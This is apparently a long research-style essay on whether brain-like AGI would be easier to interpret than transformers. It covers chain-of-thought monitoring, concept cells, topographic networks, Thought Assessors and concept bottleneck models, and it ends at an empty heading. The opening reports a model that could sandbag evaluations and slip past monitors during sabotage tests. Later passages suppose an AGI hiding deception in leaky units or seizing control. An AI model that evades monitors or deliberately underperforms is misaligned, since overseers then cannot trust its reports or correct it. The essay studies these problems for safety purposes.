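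A chain of thought is a useful label only if it includes the reasoning that matters, and it may be doing so less reliably. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. It could also sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

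OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in text that appears to be about something else, but it says the results show a need for ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

Changes in transformer design may also make written reasoning less informative. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes its activity through the same layers more than once before producing a token. Several safety researchers told the magazine that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until models could reason without leaving any readable steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Astra's developer to lead work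 on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought readable.

A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it has to write something down to continue a computation for longer than those layers allow. The cortex is full of loops, and a person can think for several minutes without saying a word. A brain-like AGI could presumably do the same, so its developers couldn't count on a written record of its reasoning. If language models come to rely more on internal loops, this advantage over brain-like AGI will shrink.

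## Do sparse, local or modular codes break the parallel?

The cortex has some features that could make a brain-like AGI easier to interpret than a transformer. Some human neurons respond to one person or object and almost nothing else that researchers present. In many cortical areas, neighbouring neurons respond to similar things. According to some theories, the cortex also stores knowledge in formats people could recognise, such as maps of places or models of objects. Engineers have begun to build several of these features into artificial networks.

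Most of the features make it easier to find the units that carry a concept. A few also help with naming, but the names still come from the people who choose the pictures, words or sentences for the test.

### Concept cells

In a sparse code, each unit responds to very few things, so only a small share of units is active at once. The best evidence for such a code in people comes from concept cells, which Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and his colleagues first described in 2005. A concept cell responds to different pictures of the same person or object, and often to the written and spoken name as well. The best-known one responded to the actress Jennifer Aniston. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) reviews the evidence, which comes from people with severe epilepsy. Surgeons implant electrodes to find where a patient's seizures start, and researchers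 use the same electrodes to record single neurons in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus.

In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,415 units in 17 patients and looked for concept cells among them. About half the units were single neurons, and the rest were mixed signals from several neurons that the electrode couldn't separate.

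1. In the morning, they showed each patient 100 to 150 pictures, six times each.
2. They kept up to 12 pictures that had produced a response in some unit.
3. In the evening, they showed those pictures again, along with the written names of the people or things in them.

The researchers found 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, and counted as concept cells only the 86 that also responded to the matching name. They then taught the patients a story built from the pictures. When patients recalled an item, its concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala became more active before the picture appeared, so the cells were not simply responding to an image.

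The response also seems to stay the same when the context changes. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, recorded 737 units in nine patients who learned two different stories about the same person or place. Of the 33 units that responded to one of the people or places, only one responded differently in the two stories. A program that read the activity of all the units identified the person or place in 84% of trials, but identified the story in only 46%, when guessing would give 50%. A name that fitted one of these cells in one story would therefore fit it in the other. Hippocampal neurons in rodents and monkeys often do change their responses with context, so this stability may be peculiar to humans.

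If a brain-like AGI had concept cells for everything it knew, finding a concept would be much easier than in a transformer. Developers would not need a sparse autoencoder, because the concepts would already be separate. The cells would also respond to words, so to find the concept of Alzheimer's disease, a programmer could enter the name, note which units became active, and check them against descriptions and brain scans.

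She could test far more concepts than a neurosurgical team can. A recent study of 1,770 neurons, *Characterization of the spatiotemporal representations of visual, semantic, and memorability features*, used 500 pictures in each of its two tasks. Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that people know roughly 30,000 categories of objects. Showing one picture from every category six times, at one second each, would take 50 hours. That is too long for a patient recovering from surgery, but not for a computer, which could also record every unit at once. The small number of known concept cells is therefore due more to the limits of brain surgery than to those of the code.

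### What the names of concept cells leave out

The names that researchers give to concept cells often leave out some of what the cells respond to. A neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, but not to the rest of the cast. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe another that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both appeared in *Rocky* films, but not to Sylvester Stallone. A third responded to aeroplanes and to Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the comedy *Airplane!*. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes a neuron in the smell-processing cortex that responded to the smell, picture and written name of liquorice, and also to the smell of anise, a common ingredient of liquorice sweets.

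A rough calculation suggests that extra responses like these are common. If each unit responded to just one of 30,000 categories, and the categories were spread evenly among the units, 150 pictures would have a 1 in 200 chance of including the right category for any given unit. Niediek and colleagues would then have found about seven concept cells among 1,415 units, but they found 86. Part of the excess is probably because concept cells tend to respond to familiar things, and researchers can choose familiar pictures. Units that mix several neurons would also raise the count. But many concept cells probably respond to several things, most of which researchers haven't tested.

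The extra responses would matter to a programmer who wanted to attach a goal to a concept, because an AGI that valued whatever activated its "liquorice" unit would value anise too. Arruda and Quian Quiroga attribute the actor examples to associations from the patient's own experience, and report that neurons can acquire such associations within hours. If so, a complete description of what such a neuron represents would have to include part of the patient's life history.

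Researchers also disagree about what some of these neurons respond to. A 2025 study proposed that they respond to visual features shared by similar-looking faces rather than to a person's identity. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the study presented each picture only once and used a lenient criterion for counting a response. They add that the neurons responded too late for ordinary visual processing. Quian Quiroga is defending his own theory, but the visual-feature explanation would not easily account for cells that respond to a written name.

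Even a correctly named concept cell may reveal little about what the system believes. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe these cells as lacking detail and acting as pointers to fuller representations in the neocortex. Someone who found the unit for Alzheimer's disease would still have to look elsewhere to learn what the system believes causes the disease.

### Combinations in the neocortex

The neocortex would hold most of the world model, and its code looks less tidy. Jamali, Grannan and colleagues recorded 287 units in the prefrontal cortex of 13 people awake during brain surgery (*Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, 2024). The patients listened to roughly 130 sentences containing some 460 different words. The researchers used a computer model of word meanings to sort the words into nine groups, including food, animals and actions.

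Forty-eight units responded selectively to one or two of these groups. Using the selective units together, a program could assign a word to the right group 36% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. This is good evidence that single neurons in the neocortex carry information about meaning. But "food" is a much broader label than "liquorice", and it came from the researchers' groups. A neuron that responded only to breakfast foods would look like a food neuron in this test.

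The labels also depended on context. Jamali and colleagues scored each unit's selectivity from 0, for equal responses to all groups, to 1, for responses to only one. In one set of recordings, the average score fell from 0.34 when patients heard sentences to 0.19 when they heard the same words in random order. So a unit that looked like a food neuron during sentences might be only weakly selective for food words in a random list.

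Many neurons in the neocortex respond to combinations of factors, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. In the nonlinear form, the response to two factors together differs from the sum of the responses to each. For example, a neuron might fire when an animal appears during task A, but not respond to animals or task A in general.

Such neurons are useful to the brain. Suppose a monkey has to look left when it sees an animal in task A or a tool in task B, and right otherwise. A neuron that can only add up weighted inputs can't work this out from one unit for animals and another for task A. With a third unit that fires only for animals in task A, it can:

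left = 1 − animal − task A + 2 × (animal in task A)

Each term on the right is 1 when it applies and 0 when it doesn't, so the sum is 1 for an animal in task A or a tool in task B, and 0 in the other two cases. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* describes this kind of easy readout as a major advantage of mixed selectivity. The mixing that makes the information easy for another neuron to use also makes individual units harder for people to name.

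Recordings from monkeys show that a single name for a unit could be misleading. *Abstract deliberation by visuomotor neurons in prefrontal cortex* describes recordings of 126 units in one monkey and 363 in another, made while the animals reported a judgement about a category by moving their eyes. Units that carried more information about the direction of the eye movement also tended to carry more about the category, but a unit's preferred direction gave no obvious clue to its preferred category. Information about the category peaked before the signal to move in about two-thirds of the units, and information about the movement peaked after the signal in a similar share, so the best name for a unit could depend on when someone looked at it.

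The prefrontal cortex also contains purer units. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports neurons that responded only to a number or only to a decision, alongside many mixed ones. Learning may increase the mixing, at least in some areas. In the smell-processing cortex, *Acquisition of non-olfactory encoding improves odour discrimination in olfactory cortex* found that 47.8% of the neurons analysed in animals' first session typically responded mainly to a single variable. In trained animals, 30.6% belonged to groups that combined odour with variables such as visual context, reward or licking. The researchers used different animals for the two stages, so they couldn't track changes in individual neurons.

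Mixed selectivity and concept cells are less opposed than they seem. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* treats the "Jennifer Aniston" neuron as an extreme case of mixing, since such a neuron might respond to the combination of "female", "actress" and "blonde-haired" but not to any of those properties alone. It looks purely selective only because the combination has a name. Some neurons that now look mixed could likewise each stand for one concept that nobody has tested. That would make it easier to find the unit that represents a concept, but not to identify which concept it represents.

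### Maps and regions

Topography is the arrangement of a network so that units close together respond to similar things. The face patches described earlier are an example from the cortex. Engineers can produce topography in an artificial network by placing its units on an imaginary grid and adding a penalty to training:

total loss = task loss + α × Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²

The sum covers every pair of neighbouring units i and j, w is a unit's list of connection weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Neighbours with very different weights add a lot to the loss, so training pushes their weights to become more similar.

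Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, tested whether topographic training makes a network easier to interpret. They trained small image-recognition transformers on 100 categories, with and without the topographic penalty. For each of 20 categories, they selected the 16 units that responded most strongly to it. They copied those units' activity from a picture in the category into the network while it processed a different picture, and measured how much the network's answer changed.

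In ordinary networks, copying the 16 chosen units had 1.68 times the effect of copying 16 random ones. With the strongest penalty, this rose to 2.79, so a small group of units had more influence over the answer. But individual units became no more selective. On a scale where 1 means responding to a single category, their average was 0.234 without the penalty and 0.236 with it. The influential units were also only about 6% closer together on the grid, and accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6%. Ranka and colleagues argue that tests of single neurons can miss real gains in interpretability. But those gains would help a developer find groups of units without helping her understand what any one unit meant.

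In a larger experiment, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a model that handles text, images and sound, so that its units formed a single sheet (*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*). They used no category labels or brain data in this training. The resulting model, Topo-Omni, had separate regions that responded to faces, places, written words, speech and voices. Other regions responded to meaningful sentences, difficult arithmetic and questions about what people believe.

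The researchers in effect supplied the labels when they looked for the regions with localisers, which are sets of examples that neuroscientists designed to find known areas of the human brain. The face localiser, for instance, compares faces with objects, and it picked out 339 units. Without a localiser, a developer would see patches of activity but wouldn't know what they were for. The content of the regions also didn't depend on the spatial map, since a version of the model without the spatial penalty matched the responses of human brain regions about as well.

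AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for regions that nobody had proposed. They grouped videos by how the model represented them, and found one group that seemed to be about animals and another about natural landscapes. They used these groups to predict similar regions in the human brain, and found support in scans of people watching films. They named the groups only after finding them, which is closer to what Byrnes's programmer would need. But a person still had to recognise what the videos in each group had in common. This is easy when they all show animals, but would be much harder if they were grouped because they made a charismatic salesperson think of the same trick.

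Topographic maps are harder to interpret for language. *Topoformer* (2025) introduced transformer language models with a topographic layout and compared them with the brain's language network. The paper expresses hope that topography will help with interpretability, but reports that the main dimensions of organisation, in both the model and the brain, "were not easily interpreted". Words that lie close together on such a map are presumably alike in some way, but people may not have a name for the similarity.

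The two helpful features also tend to occur in different parts of the brain. The hippocampus has concept cells, but Arruda and Quian Quiroga report that neighbouring ones typically respond to unrelated things, so knowing what one cell responds to doesn't help predict what the next one does. Areas of the neocortex that specialise in faces or places have a spatial layout, but their neurons usually respond to a whole category. A designer could try to combine the two features in an AGI, but copying the cortex wouldn't guarantee both.

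### Dragon Hatchling's synapses

The start-up Pathway makes a stronger claim for its brain-inspired language model, Dragon Hatchling. The company's researchers say in *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) that interpretability is built into the design. The model has ordinary weights that stay fixed after training. It also has synapses, connections that change strength as it reads and so act as its working memory.

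The synapses follow a version of Hebbian learning. When one neuron's activity is followed by another's, the synapse from the first to the second grows by the product of the two activities, so it doesn't change if either neuron is silent. The Decoder's *A new language model design draws inspiration from the structure* reports that only about 5% of the model's neurons are active at any time. If that holds for the neurons on both sides of a synapse, only about one synapse in 400 changes at each step, which makes it easier to see which changes go with which words.

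Kosowski and colleagues trained a model on European Parliament transcripts, then looked for synapses whose strength distinguished sentences about a concept from other sentences. They found one for currencies and another for countries. The currency synapse strengthened after "British Pound" in English and after "livre sterling" in French. To test the currency synapse, they had ChatGPT write 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that didn't mention currencies. The currency sentence produced the higher synapse value in about 95% of all possible pairs of one currency sentence and one politics sentence.

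This is a good result for finding a unit. A search through a huge number of synapses would probably find one that fitted the original sentences by chance, but a chance match would be unlikely to do so well on 100 new ones. The synapse also responds in two languages, so it doesn't just detect a particular string of letters.

The evidence for the synapse's name is weaker. None of the comparison sentences mentioned currencies, but the test doesn't show how the synapse would respond to sentences about prices, banks or trade, so it might stand for money in general or for financial news. The researchers also chose the concept before they looked for the synapse, so the method works only for concepts that someone already has in mind. Multilingual responses don't require a brain-like design, since Templeton and colleagues found them in an ordinary transformer.

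Scale is another reason for caution. Pathway compared Dragon Hatchling with GPT-2-style transformers of up to a billion weights, which are tiny by current standards. Even a version with 24 million weights has 8,192 neurons in each of its four groups, so each group has about 67 million possible synapses, of which the company has named a handful. Kosowski and colleagues also found that the trained network's connections form modules, with more links within modules than between them. These modules could help people divide up the work of reading the model, but nobody designed them, so people would still have to work out what each one represents.

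### Graphs and object models

Some brain-inspired systems use a format that people can inspect directly. Dileep George and his co-workers developed clone-structured graphs as a model of how the hippocampus learns the layout of places. The system moves around a small environment and receives simple observations, such as the colour of the floor. Many places look the same, so it keeps several copies, or clones, of each observation and learns which clone tends to follow which after each movement. When training goes well, each clone stands for one place, and a drawing of the links between clones looks like a map of the room. The units are therefore easy to find, and each already has a partial label, such as "a red floor tile". A person can work out the rest by comparing the graph with the room. This works because the room is small and the person already knows its shape. A graph of ideas in contract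 law would have no known layout to compare it with.

The Thousand Brains theory, proposed by Jeff Hawkins and his colleagues, holds that small columns of the cortex each learn models of whole objects. Each model stores features at locations in a reference frame, a set of coordinates fixed to the object. A model of a mug would record a curved handle at one side and a round rim at the top, wherever the mug was. Software based on the theory, called Monty, learns such models of household objects by moving simulated sensors over them. Anyone can plot the stored points and see a mug, so the format helps with both finding and naming. Hawkins suggests that people use reference frames for abstract knowledge too. But while the axes for a mug are familiar directions in space, somebody would have to interpret the axes for mortgages before a plot meant anything.

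### Running the model from the top down

Predictive coding is a theory in which each level of the cortex predicts the activity of the level below, and only the errors travel upwards. In a network built this way, an engineer could switch on one high-level unit, let its predictions pass down to the pixels, and look at the resulting picture. The picture would show what the unit disposes the system to expect, which is roughly what the Jacobian lens does for words.

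Of all the features considered here, this one would help most directly with naming. The model would produce its own example of the concept, so the engineer wouldn't have to guess the concept in advance. If a unit produced dogs, cats and sheep on different runs, she would know that "dog" was too narrow. But she would have to find the unit another way, and the method works only if the concept has a recognisable appearance. A unit for mortgages might produce a picture of a house, a bank or a sheet of paper. The hunch that the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality might help with a certain kind of problem has no appearance. At best the model might produce a blurry page of symbols, which wouldn't tell her when the hunch applied.

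### Which tasks become easier?

The table shows how each feature affects the three reading tasks.

| Feature | Finding the units | Naming them | Keeping names correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept cells | Easier, since single units carry concepts | Easier for things with pictures and words, but names are often incomplete | Responses held across two stories, and in some cells overnight |
| Mixed selectivity | Harder | Harder, since a unit may need several names | The best name can depend on the task or the moment |
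| Topographic maps | Easier for regions, but not for single units | Possible for broad categories, using examples people chose | Unknown |
| Dragon Hatchling's synapses | Easier for a few concepts in small models | Researchers supplied the names and tested one on new sentences | Unknown |
| Clone-structured graphs | Easy in small environments | Partly built in, through the attached observation | Unknown |
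| Object reference frames | Easy for physical objects | Easier for objects with a familiar shape | Unknown |
| Top-down generation | Little help | Easier for things people can see or hear | A repeat test could reveal a change |

The evidence mostly suggests that these features help with finding units and hardly at all with naming them, as one might expect. But topography helps less with finding than expected, because it groups related units without making each one clearer, and some features help more with naming. A unit that responds to a written word is already linked to a name, and a generated picture can suggest a name that nobody had thought of. This help with naming is greatest for concepts that are already easy to describe, such as people, objects and places, and weakest for the rules of thumb that Byrnes expects to be hardest to put into words.

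### Does "easier" help without a plan?

Byrnes accepts that a brain-like model might be easier to interpret than the alternatives, but he doesn't think this matters much, because "easier" is useful only to someone who has a workable plan. Commenting on another brain-inspired design, he said that interpreting it seemed extraordinarily hard, if not impossible, but that other approaches would be even worse. In the 2026 exchange that produced the example of ten million nodes, he compared the choice to one between two asteroids, one 100 kilometres across and the other 150. Anyone would choose the smaller one, but either would kill everybody.

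The comparison assumes that even the easier case is far beyond what people can manage. Physicists know roughly what size of asteroid is too big to manage, but nobody knows the equivalent limit for reading a world model. The difference between the easier and harder cases could therefore still decide whether a plan works.

His opponent did propose a plan, described earlier, to test actions inside a separate world model. He expected a brain-like world model to be more compact than today's largest language models and to divide up the world more as people do. If the simulations went badly, developers would throw away the policy, the part of the system that chooses actions. They wouldn't need to read the policy, which might store its features in superposition. He thought this would be much easier than working out the brain's learning algorithms.

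Each part of the plan depends on something no one has shown. A model that copied the cortex would be compact only if engineers could get the same abilities from far fewer connections. If the model divided up the world as people do, more of its concepts would match existing words, making them easier to name. But Topo-Omni matches human brain activity no better than its non-topographic counterpart, so at least this cortex-like feature, topography, doesn't make a model's concepts more human.

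Someone or something would also have to check the simulations' results quickly. Byrnes estimates that a person consults their world model about five times a second while acting, or 18,000 times an hour. At that rate, a human checker who spent a minute on each result would take 300 hours to check one hour of the AGI's activity. A program could keep up, but it would need reliable labels for the outcomes it was supposed to catch.

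It may also be hard to separate the policy from a system that closely resembles the cortex. The monkeys' prefrontal units that carried information about a category also carried information about the animal's upcoming movement. *Anterior cingulate neurons combine outcome monitoring of past decisions* similarly reports that many neurons in another frontal area combined the history of earlier trials with the animal's current movements. An engineer could still design a brain-like AGI with a clean boundary between knowing and choosing, but the design would differ from the brain in that respect.

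## Can names be built in while the model learns?

The cortex's own features are little help in naming its concepts, but engineers could add names while a model is learning. They could train small predictors to recognise chosen topics in the model's activity, or build the model so that its output must pass through concepts people have named. Byrnes has proposed using predictors, based on how he thinks evolution solved a similar problem.

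### How the genome points at a learned concept

The genome can't specify which neurons will represent the idea of having descendants, because neurons take on that role only as a person learns. Alex Turner's *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) makes the same argument about most of what people care about. Turner, an AI safety researcher, imagines an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. Before training, she can't write a program that reads off how many trees the AI believes there are, because she doesn't know which circuits will encode trees or how. He argues that the genome likewise can't hard-wire a circuit that fires whenever someone thinks about death, family or being cheated. It can hard-wire a detector for cute faces, because signals from the retina arrive along predictable routes.

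Turner considers whether concepts might form in predictable places relative to one another, so that an innate circuit could find them. He rejects this because people blind from birth have a differently organised cortex but still care about other people. This evidence is weaker than he suggests, since blind people also have face-responsive regions in the temporal lobe. Still, even a predictable region contains many cells, and the circuit would have to pick out the right ones. Turner's estimate of the chance that the genome has direct access to several such concepts rose from 4% to 8%, then fell to 3%.

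One commenter replied that evolution solved the problem with stand-ins. A newly hatched chick has an innate circuit that responds to large moving things that stay nearby. These are nearly always its parents, so the chick's learned circuits come to recognise its parents in particular. If the first such thing is a person or a glider, the chick follows that instead. Turner answered that a chick's senses can detect its parents directly, so this was never a hard case. He couldn't think of a stand-in for "someone is cheating me" reliable enough to explain why people care so much about punishing cheats.

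Turner's answer limits how many concepts evolution could have reached this way. But the chick shows that an innate reaction can become attached to a learned concept without any gene specifying where the concept is, as long as a simple signal usually occurs at the same time.

Byrnes thinks the brain does this with Thought Assessors. His *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* explains that the innate Steering Subsystem processes some sensory signals itself. Visual signals, for example, go to both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus in the brainstem. Innate circuits can therefore detect a few important things without the cortex, and the brain can use those detections to train a predictor. Each time a child eats cake, innate circuits detect sugar and trigger salivation, while a Thought Assessor learns to predict the salivation from the cortex's current activity. Eventually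 the thought of cake alone makes the child's mouth water, although no gene specified which neurons would stand for cake.

### Thirty thousand Thought Assessors

The engineers of a brain-like AGI could choose its Thought Assessors. Byrnes suggests some that would affect the AGI's motives, such as one that assesses whether a plan involves deceiving anyone. He also suggests a set of 30,000 purely for interpretability, one for each word in the dictionary.

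1. The AGI watches videos, and its world model becomes active in response.
2. For each moment of video, people or software supply a label for every word. The "dog" label is 1 if that moment has something to do with dogs and 0 if not.
3. Each assessor reads the world model's activity and outputs a number.
4. A learning rule compares the number with the label and adjusts the assessor to reduce the difference.
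5. When the AGI goes to work, the developers switch off the labelled videos and freeze the assessors.

The outputs of these word assessors go only to the programmers, who use them for testing, debugging and monitoring. The outputs don't affect what the AGI wants.

Here is a small example of the learning rule. Suppose the world model has four units. Unit 1 responds to dogs, unit 2 to furry animals, unit 3 to parks and unit 4 to mortgages, but nobody knows this. The "dog" assessor multiplies each unit's activity, x, by a weight, w, and adds up the results:

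y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

All four weights start at 0. The AGI watches a dog running through a park, so the activities are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the label is 1. The assessor outputs 0, which is too low by 1. A standard learning rule then changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the unit's activity:

new w = old w + 0.2 × (label − y) × x

The weights become 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. If the clip played again, the output would be 0.6, which is closer to the label. But the weight for parks is now the same as the weight for dogs. Suppose the next clip shows a cat in a park, so the activities are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the label is 0. The assessor outputs 0.4, which is too high, so the rule lowers the weights for furry animals and parks to 0.12 and leaves the weight for dogs at 0.2. After enough varied clips, nearly all the weight would be on unit 1.

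The programmers would then have a dog detector and a good clue to what unit 1 represents. If the model spread its concept of a dog over many units, the weights would spread out too, and the detector could still work. An assessor can therefore help find and name a concept, as long as somebody has chosen it in advance.

Labelling by hand would be a huge job. With one label per second for each of 30,000 words, an hour of video needs 108 million labels. Software could supply many of them, for example by searching subtitles for each word, though it would have to avoid labelling hot dogs as dogs. Byrnes is less worried about the computing power needed to run the assessors. He can't rule out that even ten million of them would work well enough and add only 1% to the AGI's computing needs.

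### What a high "dog" score leaves out

Programmers can infer from a high score on the "dog" assessor that the AGI's current thought has something to do with dogs, but not what the AGI is thinking about them. For example, it might be planning to walk a dog or to poison one.

Reading several scores together helps only a little. If "dog", "child" and "bite" all score high, a programmer can guess that a dog has bitten a child, but the scores would be the same if the child had bitten the dog. The Jacobian lens has the same weakness in transformers. The developers could add assessors for whole statements, but a dictionary of 30,000 words allows 27 trillion three-word sequences. Byrnes expects machine-learning specialists could improve on his scheme by using language models, which represent words in context. They would then have to check that the descriptions were true, which is already a problem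 for automatic descriptions of transformers.

The assessors would also have to be very accurate. If each one wrongly gave a high score 1% of the time, about 300 irrelevant words would appear at any moment. Reducing that to three would require an error rate of one in 10,000. Some concepts also have no dictionary entry, such as a charismatic salesperson's rule of thumb or an idea the AGI has invented itself. Byrnes accepts that the assessors may give people only a small and distorted view of the world model.

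### Labels from watching other people

Byrnes's main worry about the training signal, which he calls the first-person problem, is that videos show other people. An AGI might watch Alice deceive Bob in a clip labelled "deception". The assessor would learn to recognise thoughts about one person deceiving another, but the programmers most need to know when the AGI itself is planning to deceive someone.

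The difference is even more important if an assessor affects the AGI's motives. Developers would be glad to have an AGI that disliked being deceptive itself, but one that disliked deception by people could be extremely dangerous, because it might try to take control to stop them.

The developers could instead let the AGI act and label its own actions. But some of those actions might be dangerous, and people can label a lie only if they notice it, so the assessor might learn to recognise "I was caught lying" instead of "I lied". One reader suggested showing the AGI labelled videos of itself. This would connect the labels to the right individual, but people would still have to notice the lies. Byrnes wrote a series of posts in 2024 partly to solve the first-person problem. He now has a vague idea for a solution but little hope that it would work.

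Freezing the assessors causes another problem, because the world model would keep changing. Byrnes suggests that the AGI might have to return to the labelled videos from time to time. He is also cautiously optimistic that a simple monitor could detect when the assessors had become unreliable, for example by checking whether scores that normally rise together had started to diverge. The monitor would not identify the correct label, however.

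Engineers can train the same kind of predictor, called a probe, on a transformer's activity. Byrnes's word assessors would therefore make a cortex-like model more readable, but wouldn't give it an advantage over a transformer.

### Forcing predictions through named concepts

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* raises a more basic objection to probes. A successful probe shows that people can extract some information from a model's activity, but not that the model uses it. The objection also applies to Byrnes's word assessors, because the AGI would behave the same without them.

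Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable AI, tries to solve this by making the model use the named concepts. Its method builds on concept bottleneck models, which date from 2020. The original models first scored their input on concepts that people had named, then made a prediction from those scores alone. For example, a network that identifies birds might have to decide whether a picture shows webbed feet and a flat bill before it could answer "duck".

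Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, explain how Guide Labs adapted the idea to language.

1. Software divides the training text into chunks and labels each chunk with the concepts it contains, such as "legal", "medical" or "apology".
2. A transformer processes the text as usual and produces a list of numbers for each token.
3. From that list, two small networks estimate how active each concept is, on a scale from 0 to 1. One network covers the named concepts, and the other covers extra concepts that the model can define for itself.
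4. Each concept also has its own list of numbers, which the model learns. The model multiplies each concept's list by its activity and adds up the results.
5. The model predicts the next token from this sum, without using the transformer's original list.

The labels apply to whole chunks, so the model has to work out which tokens they refer to. For each concept, it combines its estimates for the individual tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

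P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

If the estimates for three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, then P is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.64. If the chunk has the label, training raises P. Training also rewards the model for predicting text correctly, keeping the named and unnamed parts distinct, and using the unnamed part to supply what the named part lacks.

Because the last step is a sum, a developer can calculate exactly how much each concept added to the score of each possible token. She can also remove a concept's contribution by setting the concept to zero. Unlike a probe's label, a name in this design belongs to something the model uses to produce its answer.

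Guide Labs used this approach to build Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) reports that the model has about 33,000 supervised concepts, 100,000 concepts that it discovered during training, and a residual that carries whatever is left. About three-quarters of the concepts therefore came without names, even though the model was designed around names.

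The company names the discovered concepts afterwards by looking at which words each one makes more likely. These concepts include British spellings, the word "you" in six languages, and broken characters. On the company's measure of coherence, supervised concepts tend to score between 0.35 and 0.45, and discovered ones between 0.20 and 0.30. A language model rated the two groups about equally crisp, though its ratings were based only on the concepts' labels and top words.

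According to Guide Labs' own results, the concept module makes up 4% of the model's weights and reduces performance only modestly. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller-scale experiments, adding the module reduced performance slightly, and the reduction didn't grow with model size. If this holds for much larger models, the common assumption that readable models must be weak is wrong, at least for this kind of readability.

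But the readability is limited. The supervised concepts mostly describe what a passage is about, so they leave out the same things as a "dog" score. The module also comes after the transformer, which contains most of the weights, so the exact accounting covers only the step from concepts to words. To trace how the input activated a concept, Ismail and colleagues use a separate method that estimates the influence of each input token.

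Engineers building a cortex-like AGI would have to decide where to put such a bottleneck. If they put it just before the AGI's actions, the named concepts would describe what the AGI was about to do but not necessarily why. If they put it before the planning process, the AGI could make plans only from the named concepts, unless it also had unnamed ones. An AGI meant to cure Alzheimer's will probably need concepts that nobody has yet, so it could hardly do without unnamed ones.

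### When a named unit carries something else

A correctly named unit can still carry information that its name leaves out, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a classifier has to tell dogs from cats, but its bottleneck has only one concept, "animal". People label this concept 1 for every picture of a dog or a cat. The labels push the unit's activity towards 1 for both animals, but the classifier can't tell them apart unless the activity differs. Training might settle on 0.9 for dogs and 0.7 for cats.

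Tests would show the unit's activity above 0.5 for every animal, so the label would look perfect. The next layer could tell dogs from cats by checking whether the activity was above 0.8. But someone who read a score of 0.9 would take it only as high confidence that an animal was present.

In an AGI, a leak like this could hide more important information. For example, the strength of a unit called "politeness" might also encode the AGI's estimate of how easy a person is to fool. Developers could then delete every unit named "deception" without removing that estimate.

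Unnamed concepts reduce the pressure to leak because the model can store the extra information in them. Ismail and colleagues also add a penalty that grows when the named and unnamed parts of the model vary together. This discourages the model from storing the same information in both parts, but doesn't determine which part should hold it. For example, a model that stored the difference between dogs and cats only in its "animal" unit would not be penalized for it.

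In another of the company's tests, which used a more general measure of dependence, Ismail and colleagues found that the concept module and the residual became more independent in larger models. In a second test, a detector recognised the labelled concepts better from the concept module than from the residual. These are good signs that the information people have named is mostly in the concept module, where it should be. To check for leakage, a developer would also need to try predicting unrelated things from each named unit. With 33,000 named concepts, there are about a billion ordered pairs to check, before counting anything that has no name.

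### One node for every word

BriLLM, another brain-inspired language model, has all its names assigned before training starts, because each token in the vocabulary gets its own node (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Every node is connected to every other. A signal, a list of 32 numbers, travels from node to node, following the order of words in a sentence. Each connection has its own table of weights, which changes the signal as it passes. To choose the next word, the model combines the signals so far, sends the result towards every node and picks the node where it arrives strongest. Zhao and colleagues claim that this design makes every node interpretable.

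The number of weights in this design grows with the square of the vocabulary size. A vocabulary of 4,000 tokens has 16 million connections, counting each direction separately, and each connection has 1,056 weights, for a total of about 17 billion. Zhao and colleagues reduced this to about 1 billion in English and 2 billion in Chinese by sharing one set of weights among pairs of words that never occur together in the training text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need about 2.6 trillion weights before any sharing.

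Zhao and colleagues compare BriLLM's results to those of GPT-1, a 2018 OpenAI model with about 100 million weights, but their own samples are mostly incoherent. Given the start of a sentence from its training text, "In frogs, the hind legs are larger", the English model continued "than taxation arrangements and terms". They attribute the model's early state to limited computing power. They also say it is hard to train in parallel and that they don't yet know how to fine-tune it. BriLLM is therefore not evidence that a capable model could work this way.

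BriLLM's names are also less informative than they seem. The node for "frog" is easy to find, but what the model has learned about frogs is in the links between "frog" and other words, and each link is a table of weights. BriLLM's nodes have names, unlike Byrnes's ten million nodes, but a reader still has to understand the links. BriLLM also has no node for an idea that takes a whole sentence to express.

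### Names written by hand

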